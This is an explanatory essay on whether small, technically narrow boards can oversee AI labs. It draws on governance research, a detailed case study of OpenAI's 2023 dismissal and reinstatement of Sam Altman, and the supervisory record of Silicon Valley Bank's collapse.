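# Can a small, technically narrow board oversee a fast-moving AI lab? Evidence from governance failures in banks, nuclear operators and other high-risk firms

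## What a board does, and what it needs in order to oversee

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, supervises that person's work and can dismiss them. Most directors do the job part-time, alongside or after another career. At AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, a few such people are legally responsible for overseeing a technology whose dangers the labs themselves have warned about. Some labs' founding documents also put a public mission alongside or ahead of profit. It is an open question whether a small board with limited technical knowledge can do that job. The labs are too young to have much of a record, so most of the evidence comes from older industries such as banking, aircraft manufacture, oil and nuclear power, where boards faced fast growth or rare, very large accidents and sometimes failed.

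### Directors, meetings and papers

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's board either manages the business or directs the people who do, and it can have as few as one director. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025) counted an average of 10.7 directors per board in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies. Of these, 9.2 were independent, meaning they were not employees and had no financial or personal tie that would bias their judgment of management. On 65% of the boards, the chief executive was the only member who was not independent.

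These directors are mostly experienced generalists. Of those who joined S&P 500 boards in the latest year, 37% were serving or retired chief executives and 27% came from finance, according to Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot*. Only about 7% of seats turn over in a year, so a board's mix of knowledge changes slowly even when the business changes quickly.

Boards in the 2025 count met an average of 7.1 times a year, or about once every seven weeks, down from 8.1 times a decade earlier. They can move faster, since Delaware law allows meetings by telephone, and decisions without a meeting if every director consents in writing.

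Boards do much of their work in committees, small groups of directors to whom the full board can hand most of its powers. Listed companies must have three: one for audit, one for executive pay, and one for nominations and governance. Others are optional. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) examined the 2024 filings of all S&P 500 companies and found that 14.9% had a technology committee and 2.4% had a cybersecurity committee. Some committees have quite specific powers, such as one at OpenAI that can halt the release of a model.

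Before each meeting, managers write a pack of papers for the directors. According to a practitioner study that Shapira and colleagues cite, the pack at a large company is around 600 pages long and directors spend three to four hours on it, or roughly a minute for every three pages. In a survey they also cite, 57% of directors had trouble recognising the key messages in their papers, and 42% thought managers were not upfront enough about bad news.

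Gilson and Gordon (2019), two law professors who want a different model, describe today's directors in *Board 3.0* as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". They trace the current design to a 1976 book by Mel Eisenberg, who wanted part-time outsiders to monitor managers in place of the friendly advisers who then filled boards. In a post carried by the Shareholder Forum (2019), they argue that these outsiders still depend on management for facts about the company, so they rely heavily on the share price to judge how managers are doing. The share price is a poor guide to dangers that investors have also missed.

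Overseeing a company is a different job from managing it. Managers decide what to build, whom to hire and how to run things from day to day. Directors choose the chief executive, approve the largest plans, set limits on risk and check whether managers keep to them. A director who worked in the business most weeks would know far more about it, but would also come to share responsibility for the decisions the board has to check. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) makes a version of this point: directors' hours have risen over the past decade, but they cannot rise much further before people start to doubt the directors' independence.

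Large firms, especially banks, try to narrow the gap between what managers and directors know by using "three lines of defence". The operating units that take risks are responsible for controlling them. A separate risk function sets limits and challenges the units. An internal audit team checks both and reports to the board (usually to its audit committee) as well as to management. Internal audit gives directors a source of information that does not depend entirely on the chief executive. Its value depends on whether the auditors understand the technology and whether any director can understand what they report.

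### Legal duties, and who can enforce them

Directors are fiduciaries, which means they must put the interests of those they act for before their own. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* divides this obligation into a duty of loyalty (acting in good faith for the corporation, without self-dealing) and a duty of care (making informed decisions and reading critically what managers provide). Loyalty includes a duty of oversight, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and to respond to the warnings they receive.

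Courts rarely punish directors for poor judgment. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors without a conflict of interest acted properly if they took care and acted in good faith, even when the decision turned out badly. The usual test for a breach of care is gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person would do, and a company's charter can free directors from paying damages even then. Directors are also fully protected when they rely in good faith on reports from officers or from experts chosen with reasonable care. The reasoning is that shareholders want companies to take risks, and directors who feared liability would take too few. A board can therefore meet its legal duties and still oversee a dangerous technology badly.

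Ordinarily, only shareholders can hold directors to account, because they elect them and can remove or sue them. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. The form does little to change who can enforce that balance. Anthropic, itself a PBC, conceded in 2023, when explaining why it wanted more than the PBC form, that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

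Control by a nonprofit or a trust goes further. Delaware law lets a company create a special class of shares whose holder elects some or all of the directors, and in general only that holder can then remove those directors without cause. If a charity or a body of trustees holds the shares, investors cannot vote out a board that puts the mission first. OpenAI and Anthropic both have arrangements of this general kind. But a charity has no shareholders, and its directors commonly choose their own successors, so hardly anyone may be able to hold the people at the top to account if they are inattentive or wrong.

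### "Small" and "technically narrow"

Small boards are a worry partly because their directors have few hours between them. Sikora reports that independent directors now spend more than 300 hours a year on a board, up from fewer than 250 a decade ago. A survey by Spencer Stuart (2024) found 242 hours at public companies and 148 at private ones. At the public-company figures, nine independent directors together work about as much as one to one and a half full-time employees. Four outside directors at the private-company rate would supply about 600 hours a year, or fifteen weeks of one person's full-time work.

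More directors would add hours, but those hours may not ease the main limit on oversight. Shapira and colleagues argue that this limit is the attention a board can give an issue together in a meeting, which doesn't grow with the number of directors. On this view, five directors who met every fortnight would be better placed than eleven who met six times a year. A small board is clearly worse at coverage, because it has fewer seats to spread across fields, the same people have to sit on every committee, and one resignation can remove the only person who understood a subject.

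A board can be technically narrow because its directors know one relevant field well and the others hardly at all or, in the extreme case, because almost none of them know any relevant field. These two kinds of board go wrong in different ways.

A board with no technical knowledge cannot tell whether a confident answer from management is a good one, so it has to accept management's account of both the danger and the remedy. Ann Mulé and Charles Elson of the Weinberg Center, in *Directors & Boards* magazine (2014), called this a "management knowledge-captured board", one whose members are formally independent but lack the industry expertise to use their independence. Even one qualified director might improve such a board a good deal.

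When a board knows only one field, its weakness is harder for it to notice, because it does ask hard questions. If most of an AI lab's directors are machine-learning researchers, they may examine a model's test results closely but have little idea whether the company could keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model, or whether its financing would survive a bad year. Adding another researcher would not help. Shapira and colleagues point to two habits that make this worse: boards under pressure rely too much on whoever they take to be the expert, and a director who has contributed in one area tends to feel excused from the rest.

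*Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) describes how companies have begun to recruit directors for their expertise in particular fields, such as cybersecurity or climate, under pressure from investors, regulators and courts. Spencer Stuart suggests that a company facing disruption from AI may gain more from a director who has led a digital transformation than from one with specialised AI knowledge. That seems reasonable when the problem is strategy, but less so when directors have to judge whether a technical safeguard works. Boards are also not reliable judges of their own expertise. The *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025) reports that 63% of directors, but only 43% of chief executives, thought their board had expertise that matched the company's most pressing issues.

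### Four conditions

A board needs four things to oversee a danger. It needs timely information about the danger, in a form the directors can use. It needs the competence to judge that information and the authority to act on it, including the power to stop a project or dismiss the chief executive. It also needs independence from the people it oversees.

Suppose a company runs a large dam. Two of its six directors are dam engineers, none has any tie to management, and the board can order the reservoir lowered at any time. For eight months, instruments inside the dam show more and more water seeping through. The readings go to a regional manager, who reports to the board only that every inspection took place on schedule. The dam then fails. The board had competence, authority and independence, but it never saw the readings. Adding a third engineer to the board would not have helped, but a rule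 that sent the raw readings to the two already there might have saved the dam.

The closest academic counterpart to this list is the "quad model" that Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) propose in *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring*. They argue that a director is likely to monitor well only with all four of independence, expertise, bandwidth (time and attention) and motivation, because extra strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. They judge expertise by field, so a director may be good at monitoring the accounts but useless at monitoring environmental compliance. They also argue that the same person must have all four qualities. If a board's experts are all executives and its independent directors are all laypeople, it may have nobody who can oversee, even though it has both expertise and independence. The paper suggests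 ways to test the theory but does not test it, though the argument that directors need these qualities in combination is persuasive.

Hambrick and colleagues take a board's authority for granted, which is reasonable for an ordinary corporation but much less safe where a nonprofit, a trust, investors and founders all hold some of the power. The four conditions include authority but do not list time or motivation separately. Lack of time mostly shows up as a lack of information or competence, when directors do not read or do not learn. Motivation fits less easily under the four conditions. Hambrick and colleagues cite a large study by Westphal and Khanna, who found that directors tended to ostracise colleagues involved in moves such as dismissing a chief executive, so a board may have authority that its members are reluctant to use.

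Directors can be independent in one respect but not in another. S&P 500 directors earn $336,352 a year on average, 59% of it in stock, so a director with no tie to the chief executive may still have a large financial stake in the company's growth. Directors can also depend on managers for information. Mondaq's *How Independent Are Independent Directors?* summarises an argument by the legal scholars Kastiel and Nili that formally independent directors suffer "informational capture", because they lack the time, resources and knowledge to look beyond what managers choose to give them.

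### Learning from failures

Much of the detailed evidence about how boards handle danger comes from disasters, because after an explosion or a bank collapse, investigators can compel testimony and publish minutes and emails. A company that narrowly avoided a similar disaster usually leaves no such record.

This makes it easy to mistake common faults for causes. Suppose that eight in ten failed companies had no engineer on the board. If eight in ten surviving companies had none either, the failures are no evidence that engineers help. Nearly two-thirds of new directors at large companies are chief executives or financiers, so an inquiry into any failed manufacturer will probably find a board short of technical knowledge. Most inquiries will also find that managers softened bad news, since 42% of directors complain of it. Luck matters too. Hambrick and colleagues compare weak monitoring to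 smoking: it raises the odds of harm, but some companies with poor boards escape, and even the best oversight cannot guarantee a good outcome.

Hindsight also distorts judgments of boards. Investigators who know what went wrong will find the one paragraph in 600 pages that described the fatal problem. The directors read that paragraph at three pages a minute, among many others about problems that came to nothing. This does not excuse every failure by a board. Hambrick and colleagues cite a study by Miller in which journalists were the first to detect 29% of the major corporate frauds he examined, and they ask why the companies' own boards had not spotted what reporters could find in public sources.

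Some comparisons reduce these problems. The most useful are between a failed company and others that faced the same shock under different boards, such as banks that went through the same rise in interest rates. Comparing one company or industry before and after a change in oversight also helps, though other things usually change at the same time. Inspection records and near-miss reports are useful because they cover firms that had no accident. Statistical studies of many companies include the survivors, but they mostly measure profits or share prices, and catastrophes are too rare to show up well in either. Within a single case, documents written before the event are more reliable than witnesses' later memories. The case against a board is strongest when a dated warning had reached the directors, or would have reached them under a reporting rule that similar firms already used.

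## OpenAI in November 2023: a board of six dismisses its chief executive

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. No other case bears so directly on whether a small board can oversee an AI lab. The evidence is also unusually good, because several of the people involved testified under oath in the spring of 2026, in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

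### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people, for the benefit of humanity. The research soon needed more computing power than donations would pay for, so the organisation set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and left the nonprofit's board in control. Microsoft, the largest investor, had put in $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), but had no board seat. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and investors could neither elect nor remove them.

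Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about this arrangement because it was meant to resist pressure from investors. But it worked only if managers kept the board informed, according to a trial report by Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, a venture investor; Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. The board did not replace them. Of the six who remained, three ran the company: Altman, Brockman (who also chaired the board) and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy at Georgetown University.

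Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn evidence from October 2025, he had not planned it earlier because it did not seem feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. The departures changed that, but removing the chief executive still took four of the six votes, so the three outsiders needed one of his own executives to join them.

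### What the directors had not been told

Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, 2026). She testified that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board being told little. She took it as a sign that Altman did not want to help directors oversee him. Zilis, who was on the board at the time, said that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch of that size without any word to directors. Neither woman is a neutral witness. Toner lost her seat when Altman returned, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. But both say the board was not told in advance, and many other people could contradict them if that were false.

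Other complaints concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel, separate from the board of directors, set up to review risky models before release. According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner testified that directors learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, without the panel's approval. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the release, which was in India, among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

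The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, is harder to settle. According to Local News Matters, Toner said that the model was released without the panel's review and that Altman told directors it did not need one. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted the model from review, and that this was untrue. But *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) also reports that Murati made sure the panel did review the model. Sutskever had included the episode in the evidence he gave directors, but he conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether the review had happened or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. Murati's evidence therefore supports the charge that Altman misstated the legal advice, but weakens the claim that the model was not reviewed.

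Directors also believed that Altman had not been candid about his interests in an OpenAI startup fund, and that he had misreported what one of them thought about another. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that described criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley, another director, had suggested Toner should resign. McCauley denied having said it.

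Altman and Brockman did tell the board about their stakes in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, when OpenAI considered a large energy deal with it, and they did not vote on the deal. Zilis still thought it was a strange bet on an unproven technology. The ordinary rules on conflicts of interest seem to have worked when managers needed the board's approval, but they did not help directors with launches that managers never brought to them.

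### The memo and the vote

Some of the complaints about Altman were old by the time they reached the outside directors. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of them that Murati wrote in September 2022, apparently for Altman himself, about constant panic and shifting priorities. About a year later, Sutskever approached Toner with his own concerns. The outside directors asked him for supporting evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

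Sutskever wrote in the memo that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. He thought Altman should be dismissed. He confirmed all this in court in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She was also the only source for a claim that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour, and she had heard it from another colleague. Sutskever did not check the claim with that colleague. In the memo he named several people the directors might want to talk to, but he didn't know of any director who had followed up. When asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance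 of firsthand knowledge".

On November 16, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call the next day, a Friday. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president. In public they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that they had lost confidence in him.

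Toner later gave a fuller account, saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Her explanation bears most closely on a board's work, because directors who depend on managers for their facts have very little to go on once they stop believing the chief executive.

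### Four days

The directors had not prepared for the reaction to the dismissal. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but over the weekend many threatened to resign. Senior executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied, in Sutskever's recollection, that it would be consistent with the mission. According to Fortune (2023), an OpenAI lawyer told her that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once, because the dismissal might bring the company down. This warning may have frightened her, but it looks legally weak, since directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its purpose and need not keep its subsidiary alive at any cost.

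That weekend the directors also spoke to the leaders of Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Murati's support mattered most because the directors had put her in charge and relied on her evidence, but she did not back them. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and that she had pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. Toner complained that Murati never told her own team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. She also said Murati was waiting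 to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own position would determine the outcome.

Late on Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to follow them. Murati's name came first, and by Monday morning Sutskever had signed too. He later said he was trying to save the company.

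On November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

### The inquiry and the trial

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

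According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement accurately described their reasons. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not foreseen that they would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That finding is weaker than it may sound, because a board can dismiss a chief executive simply for losing its trust.

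WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Toner had told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023 that the issue was trust, not AI safety. But directors mistrusted, among other things, what Altman told them about safety reviews, so trust and safety were less separate than the summary suggests. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers distinguished between them. The committee also answered to a board appointed as part of the deal to bring Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but Zilis testified that the failure to tell the public what had really happened concerned her more than anything else.

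Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers at the trial, Toner testified that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side of the story. The board had not pulled their personnel files or asked Microsoft, other investors or customers for their views.

Altman denied the central charge and disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he said, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and he attributed the affair to misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust. Quartz reported that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and complained that the directors had given him hardly any justification. WilmerHale's findings support his complaint about the process but do not settle whether he had misled the board.

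Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on how nonprofits are run. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Microsoft's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI, and Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to know what a board's duties are. He was right on that narrow point, but his opinion depended on facts that Musk's side still had to prove, and Murati's evidence had cast doubt on one of them.

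The court never ruled on any of this, because on May 18, 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the case, saying that substantial evidence supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury found that Musk had known before August 5, 2021 of the conduct he complained about (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*), more than two years before the board dismissed Altman.

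Musk sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that jurors stopped at the first question on the form, which was about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, let alone whether Altman had lied to his directors or whether the directors were right to dismiss him. Musk said he would appeal. The trial helps us understand the board because it produced sworn testimony, which is better evidence than the anonymous briefings of 2023. The testimony is still selective, since Musk's lawyers wanted to make Altman look untrustworthy and OpenAI's lawyers wanted to make the directors look reckless.

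### Which condition failed

The four directors' problem was inexperience of corporate crises, not ignorance of AI. Sutskever was one of the best-known researchers in the field, Toner worked on catastrophic risks from AI, and D'Angelo and McCauley had both built careers in technology. Sutskever said that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced", and when a lawyer asked in what, he answered, "In board matters." The board was technically narrow in that it knew one field well but had little grasp of how employees, lawyers and a very large investor would behave once the chief executive was gone.

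The failure to share information came earlier and did more to bring on the crisis. It was also odd, because half of the six directors were executives. The outside directors learned about ChatGPT from social media, although Altman knew the launch was coming and Brockman and Sutskever, who worked for him, almost certainly did too. This fits Hambrick and colleagues' argument that one person must combine the qualities of a good monitor, since no director both knew about the launch and was independent of Altman. One more AI expert among the outsiders would have changed little, but a rule that managers must notify every director before a major release would have dealt with the ChatGPT complaint directly.

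The outsiders had no good way to check on managers either. OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline only in 2024, after the dismissal. In 2023 the fullest account of Altman's conduct reached them because one executive trusted another enough to hand over screenshots, and it included the second executive's interpretation. The board lost its main witnesses when both executives changed sides within days of the dismissal.

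The three outsiders had the independence to act that many boards lack, and they were willing to dismiss a celebrated founder at the height of his success. However, in Sutskever's deposition an OpenAI lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its links by marriage to Anthropic's founders. Sutskever recalled her as the director most supportive of a merger with Anthropic. Toner testified that it was one option worth considering among several difficult ones. None of this shows that a rival influenced the dismissal, but people were bound to ask once there was a proposal to hand OpenAI to a competitor.

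The majority of four was fragile because it depended on Sutskever, whose vote was less secure. He was an executive and held shares that he valued in 2026 at about $7 billion. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend, and there is no need to doubt him, but he was still voting on the future of his own workplace, among colleagues who were about to leave it.

The directors could legally dismiss Altman without anyone else's approval, and WilmerHale agreed that they had the right to dismiss him, but in practice their authority lasted about a weekend.

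### A weak structure or a mishandled power

A board's legal power covers official posts, contracts and property. A steelmaker whose directors dismiss the chief executive clumsily still has its steelworks, but much of OpenAI's value lay in a few hundred people who could resign and in computing power that belonged to Microsoft. The 2023 investment contract had also given Microsoft greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. During the crisis Nadella said that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Zilis took this as a claim to complete control and found it terrifying. Nadella explained at the trial that he was describing the computing power under OpenAI's models and the products built on top of them, and that he wanted to reassure people that everything would not crumble if OpenAI disappeared.

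On one view, the structure itself failed. Dismissal was the board's only strong power, and employees and Microsoft could together undo it. By Monday the directors were left with two options: Altman at OpenAI, under a nonprofit board, or Altman and most of the staff at Microsoft, under no nonprofit. Toner's remark about destroying the company makes sense if the work would have stopped, but it would have moved to Microsoft, where the directors had no say.

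The board had legal powers less drastic than dismissal, but no dependable way to use them. It could have forbidden releases without its consent or demanded regular reports on safety reviews. Both depend on honest reporting by managers, and the directors had concluded that they could not count on it. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, as Fortune (2024) reported. They had a personal stake in that conclusion, since it shifts some of the blame for the board's defeat from the directors to the design of the company's governance.

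A good deal of evidence supports the rival view that the board's power was workable and the directors used it badly. They acted on second-hand claims without hearing Altman's side, and their public explanation was too short for employees to judge. They made Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the decision, then replaced her within two days. In their letter, employees complained specifically about the process, and Murati testified that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted.

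WilmerHale's inquiry took about three months. The old board could have been more careful and commissioned something similar before it voted, or suspended Altman while outside lawyers investigated. Sutskever's fear that Altman would smother the discussions is a serious objection, and it may justify keeping the plan secret until the vote. But it does not explain why the directors still had so little to say afterwards, when they no longer needed secrecy.

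Both views seem partly right. The board's mishandling of the dismissal probably explains why it lost so quickly and completely. The structure explains why these procedural mistakes defeated it, when many boards survive worse. It is hard to know from a single case whether a patient, well-documented dismissal would have held. Some employees might have accepted it, perhaps including Murati. But Microsoft would still have had billions at risk and the ability to hire everyone, and employees with equity would still have had reason to worry about its value.

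OpenAI's later changes addressed only part of this. Besides the hotline, the new board adopted governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and more committees. In March 2024 it elected three directors who had helped to run large organisations, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, and Altman rejoined the board. The hotline let staff raise concerns without going through the chief executive, and the new directors brought the corporate experience that the old board had lacked. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she had worried about the directors who joined after Altman's return because they did not have the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced. None of these changes made it harder for staff to leave or for an investor to hire them. A restructuring in 2025 confirmed a safety committee's power to halt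 the release of a model. A board can use that power without first winning a dispute over who runs the company.

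## Silicon Valley Bank: growth that outran the board's understanding

OpenAI's directors acted quickly on evidence they had barely checked. The directors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology startups, by contrast, let managers break the bank's own risk limits on and off for years. SVB collapsed on March 10, 2023, after customers tried to withdraw about 85% of its deposits in two days. Its supervisors later published many of their confidential files, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled on the managers' conduct after a full trial, so much is known about what the directors saw and when.

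### How the danger built up

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and tie the money up for longer. SVB did this in an extreme form. Its customers were mostly startups and the funds that invest in them, and when investors invested heavily in the sector in 2020 and 2021, much of the money ended up in SVB accounts. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that SVB's assets rose from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that they grew by 271% in the three years to the end of 2021, against 29% for the banking industry.

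American deposit insurance generally covers $250,000 per customer at each bank. Companies that kept their investors' cash at SVB had far more than that, and 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with 41% at other large banks. When rumours start, uninsured customers have much more reason than insured ones to withdraw their money before others do. Many of SVB's customers also belonged to the same network of investors, so they were likely to hear the same rumours on the same day.

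SVB put much of the money into government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. These carried almost no risk of default, but most paid a fixed rate for many years. When interest rates rise, new bonds pay more, so old ones lose value. The main part of SVB's portfolio had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each one-percentage-point rise in rates cuts the bonds' value by roughly 6%. SVB held $98 billion of these bonds at the end of 2021, so a one-point rise would cost it about $6 billion.

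SVB classed these bonds as "held to maturity", meaning it intended to keep them until the borrowers repaid. Accounting rules let a bank carry such bonds at roughly what it paid for them and disclose any fall in value separately. But a bank that sells some of them generally has to revalue the rest, so SVB could not sell a few without drawing attention to its losses. As interest rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December, its unrealised losses on these bonds grew from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later. The bank's entire equity, which absorbs losses before depositors do, was $15.5 billion.

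The bank had some hedges, contracts that gain value when rates rise, on a smaller group of bonds that it might sell. In 2022 managers forecast that rates would soon fall and removed the hedges, but rates kept rising. The inspector general called this a significant error, though it was much smaller than the error of buying the bonds, judging by the sums a court later attached to each.

Higher interest rates hurt the bank in two ways. They cut the value of its bonds and made investors less willing to fund startups, which then drew on their deposits to pay staff and suppliers. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, a quarter of all deposits, and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. By comparison, Washington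 Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

### What supervisors found about the board

None of this required advanced mathematics to understand. The Federal Reserve (2023), in the letter introducing its review, called the collapse "a textbook case of mismanagement" and blamed the bank's executives, its board and the Fed's own supervisors.

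The best evidence about the board is a letter that the bank's federal and state supervisors sent to the directors on May 31, 2022, about nine months before the run, and released after the collapse (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and CDFPI, 2023). The supervisors told the board that its oversight was below the standard they expected and that none of its members had relevant experience of managing risk at a large financial institution. They also found that directors had not sufficiently challenged managers about the risk information they received. The risk committee had never met privately with the chief risk officer, who ran the bank's separate risk function. It relied heavily on the chief executive to assess the chief risk officer's performance, and the audit committee relied heavily on him to assess the chief auditor's.

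The bank's second and third lines of defence, risk management and internal audit, both failed. The chief auditor left the risk function out of the 2020 and 2021 audit plans, although it already showed signs of weakness, and the audit committee did not effectively challenge the omission. Reports to the committee lacked basic items such as a discussion of bad audit results. Supervisors also criticised the committee for never making clear what reports it needed.

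Managers' pay gave them little reason to care about risk. Supervisors found that the bank did not meaningfully consider risk failures when it set executives' bonuses. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and returns on equity through 2022, with no measure of risk. The directors who set this pay needed no technical knowledge to see that it created the wrong incentives.

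The bank removed its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, in 2022 because of concerns about her experience and qualifications. According to *SVB and Lehman Brothers*, an analysis by the governance consultancy Sodali, the post was vacant for nine of the bank's last twelve months. In ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), Rossi of the University of Maryland, a former banker, said that such a vacancy makes it hard to manage risk across a company. He was also struck by how little risk expertise the risk committee's directors seemed to have. The vacancy was a serious lapse because it covered the months when rates rose fastest. But it does not explain the main danger, since the bank had bought most of the bonds while the post was filled.

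The board knew something about finance. Kay Matthews, who joined in 2019 and became chair in April 2022, had spent 36 years at the accounting firm Ernst & Young, according to SVB Financial Group's *Kay Matthews Becomes Chair of SVB Board of Directors* (2022). She would surely have understood how held-to-maturity accounting works. But supervisors thought the board lacked experience of managing risk at a bank as big as SVB had become.

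Growth made that gap much worse. A board that was adequate for a $50 billion bank in 2018 was overseeing one four times as large by the end of 2021, and boards replace members slowly. Supervisors wrote that SVB had not adjusted how it recruited directors to suit its new size. The bank assessed the gaps in its risk management in 2020 and was assessing them again two years later, with many of the necessary staff still not hired. Record profits in 2021 also made it easy to mistake a growing risk for success.

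In 2022 one director told supervisors that controls always lag growth. That is probably true, but it is a poor excuse. SVB could not easily turn deposits away, but it could have kept the money in short-term bonds until its controls caught up, and accepted lower profits. Its choice of long-term bonds made rapid growth so dangerous.

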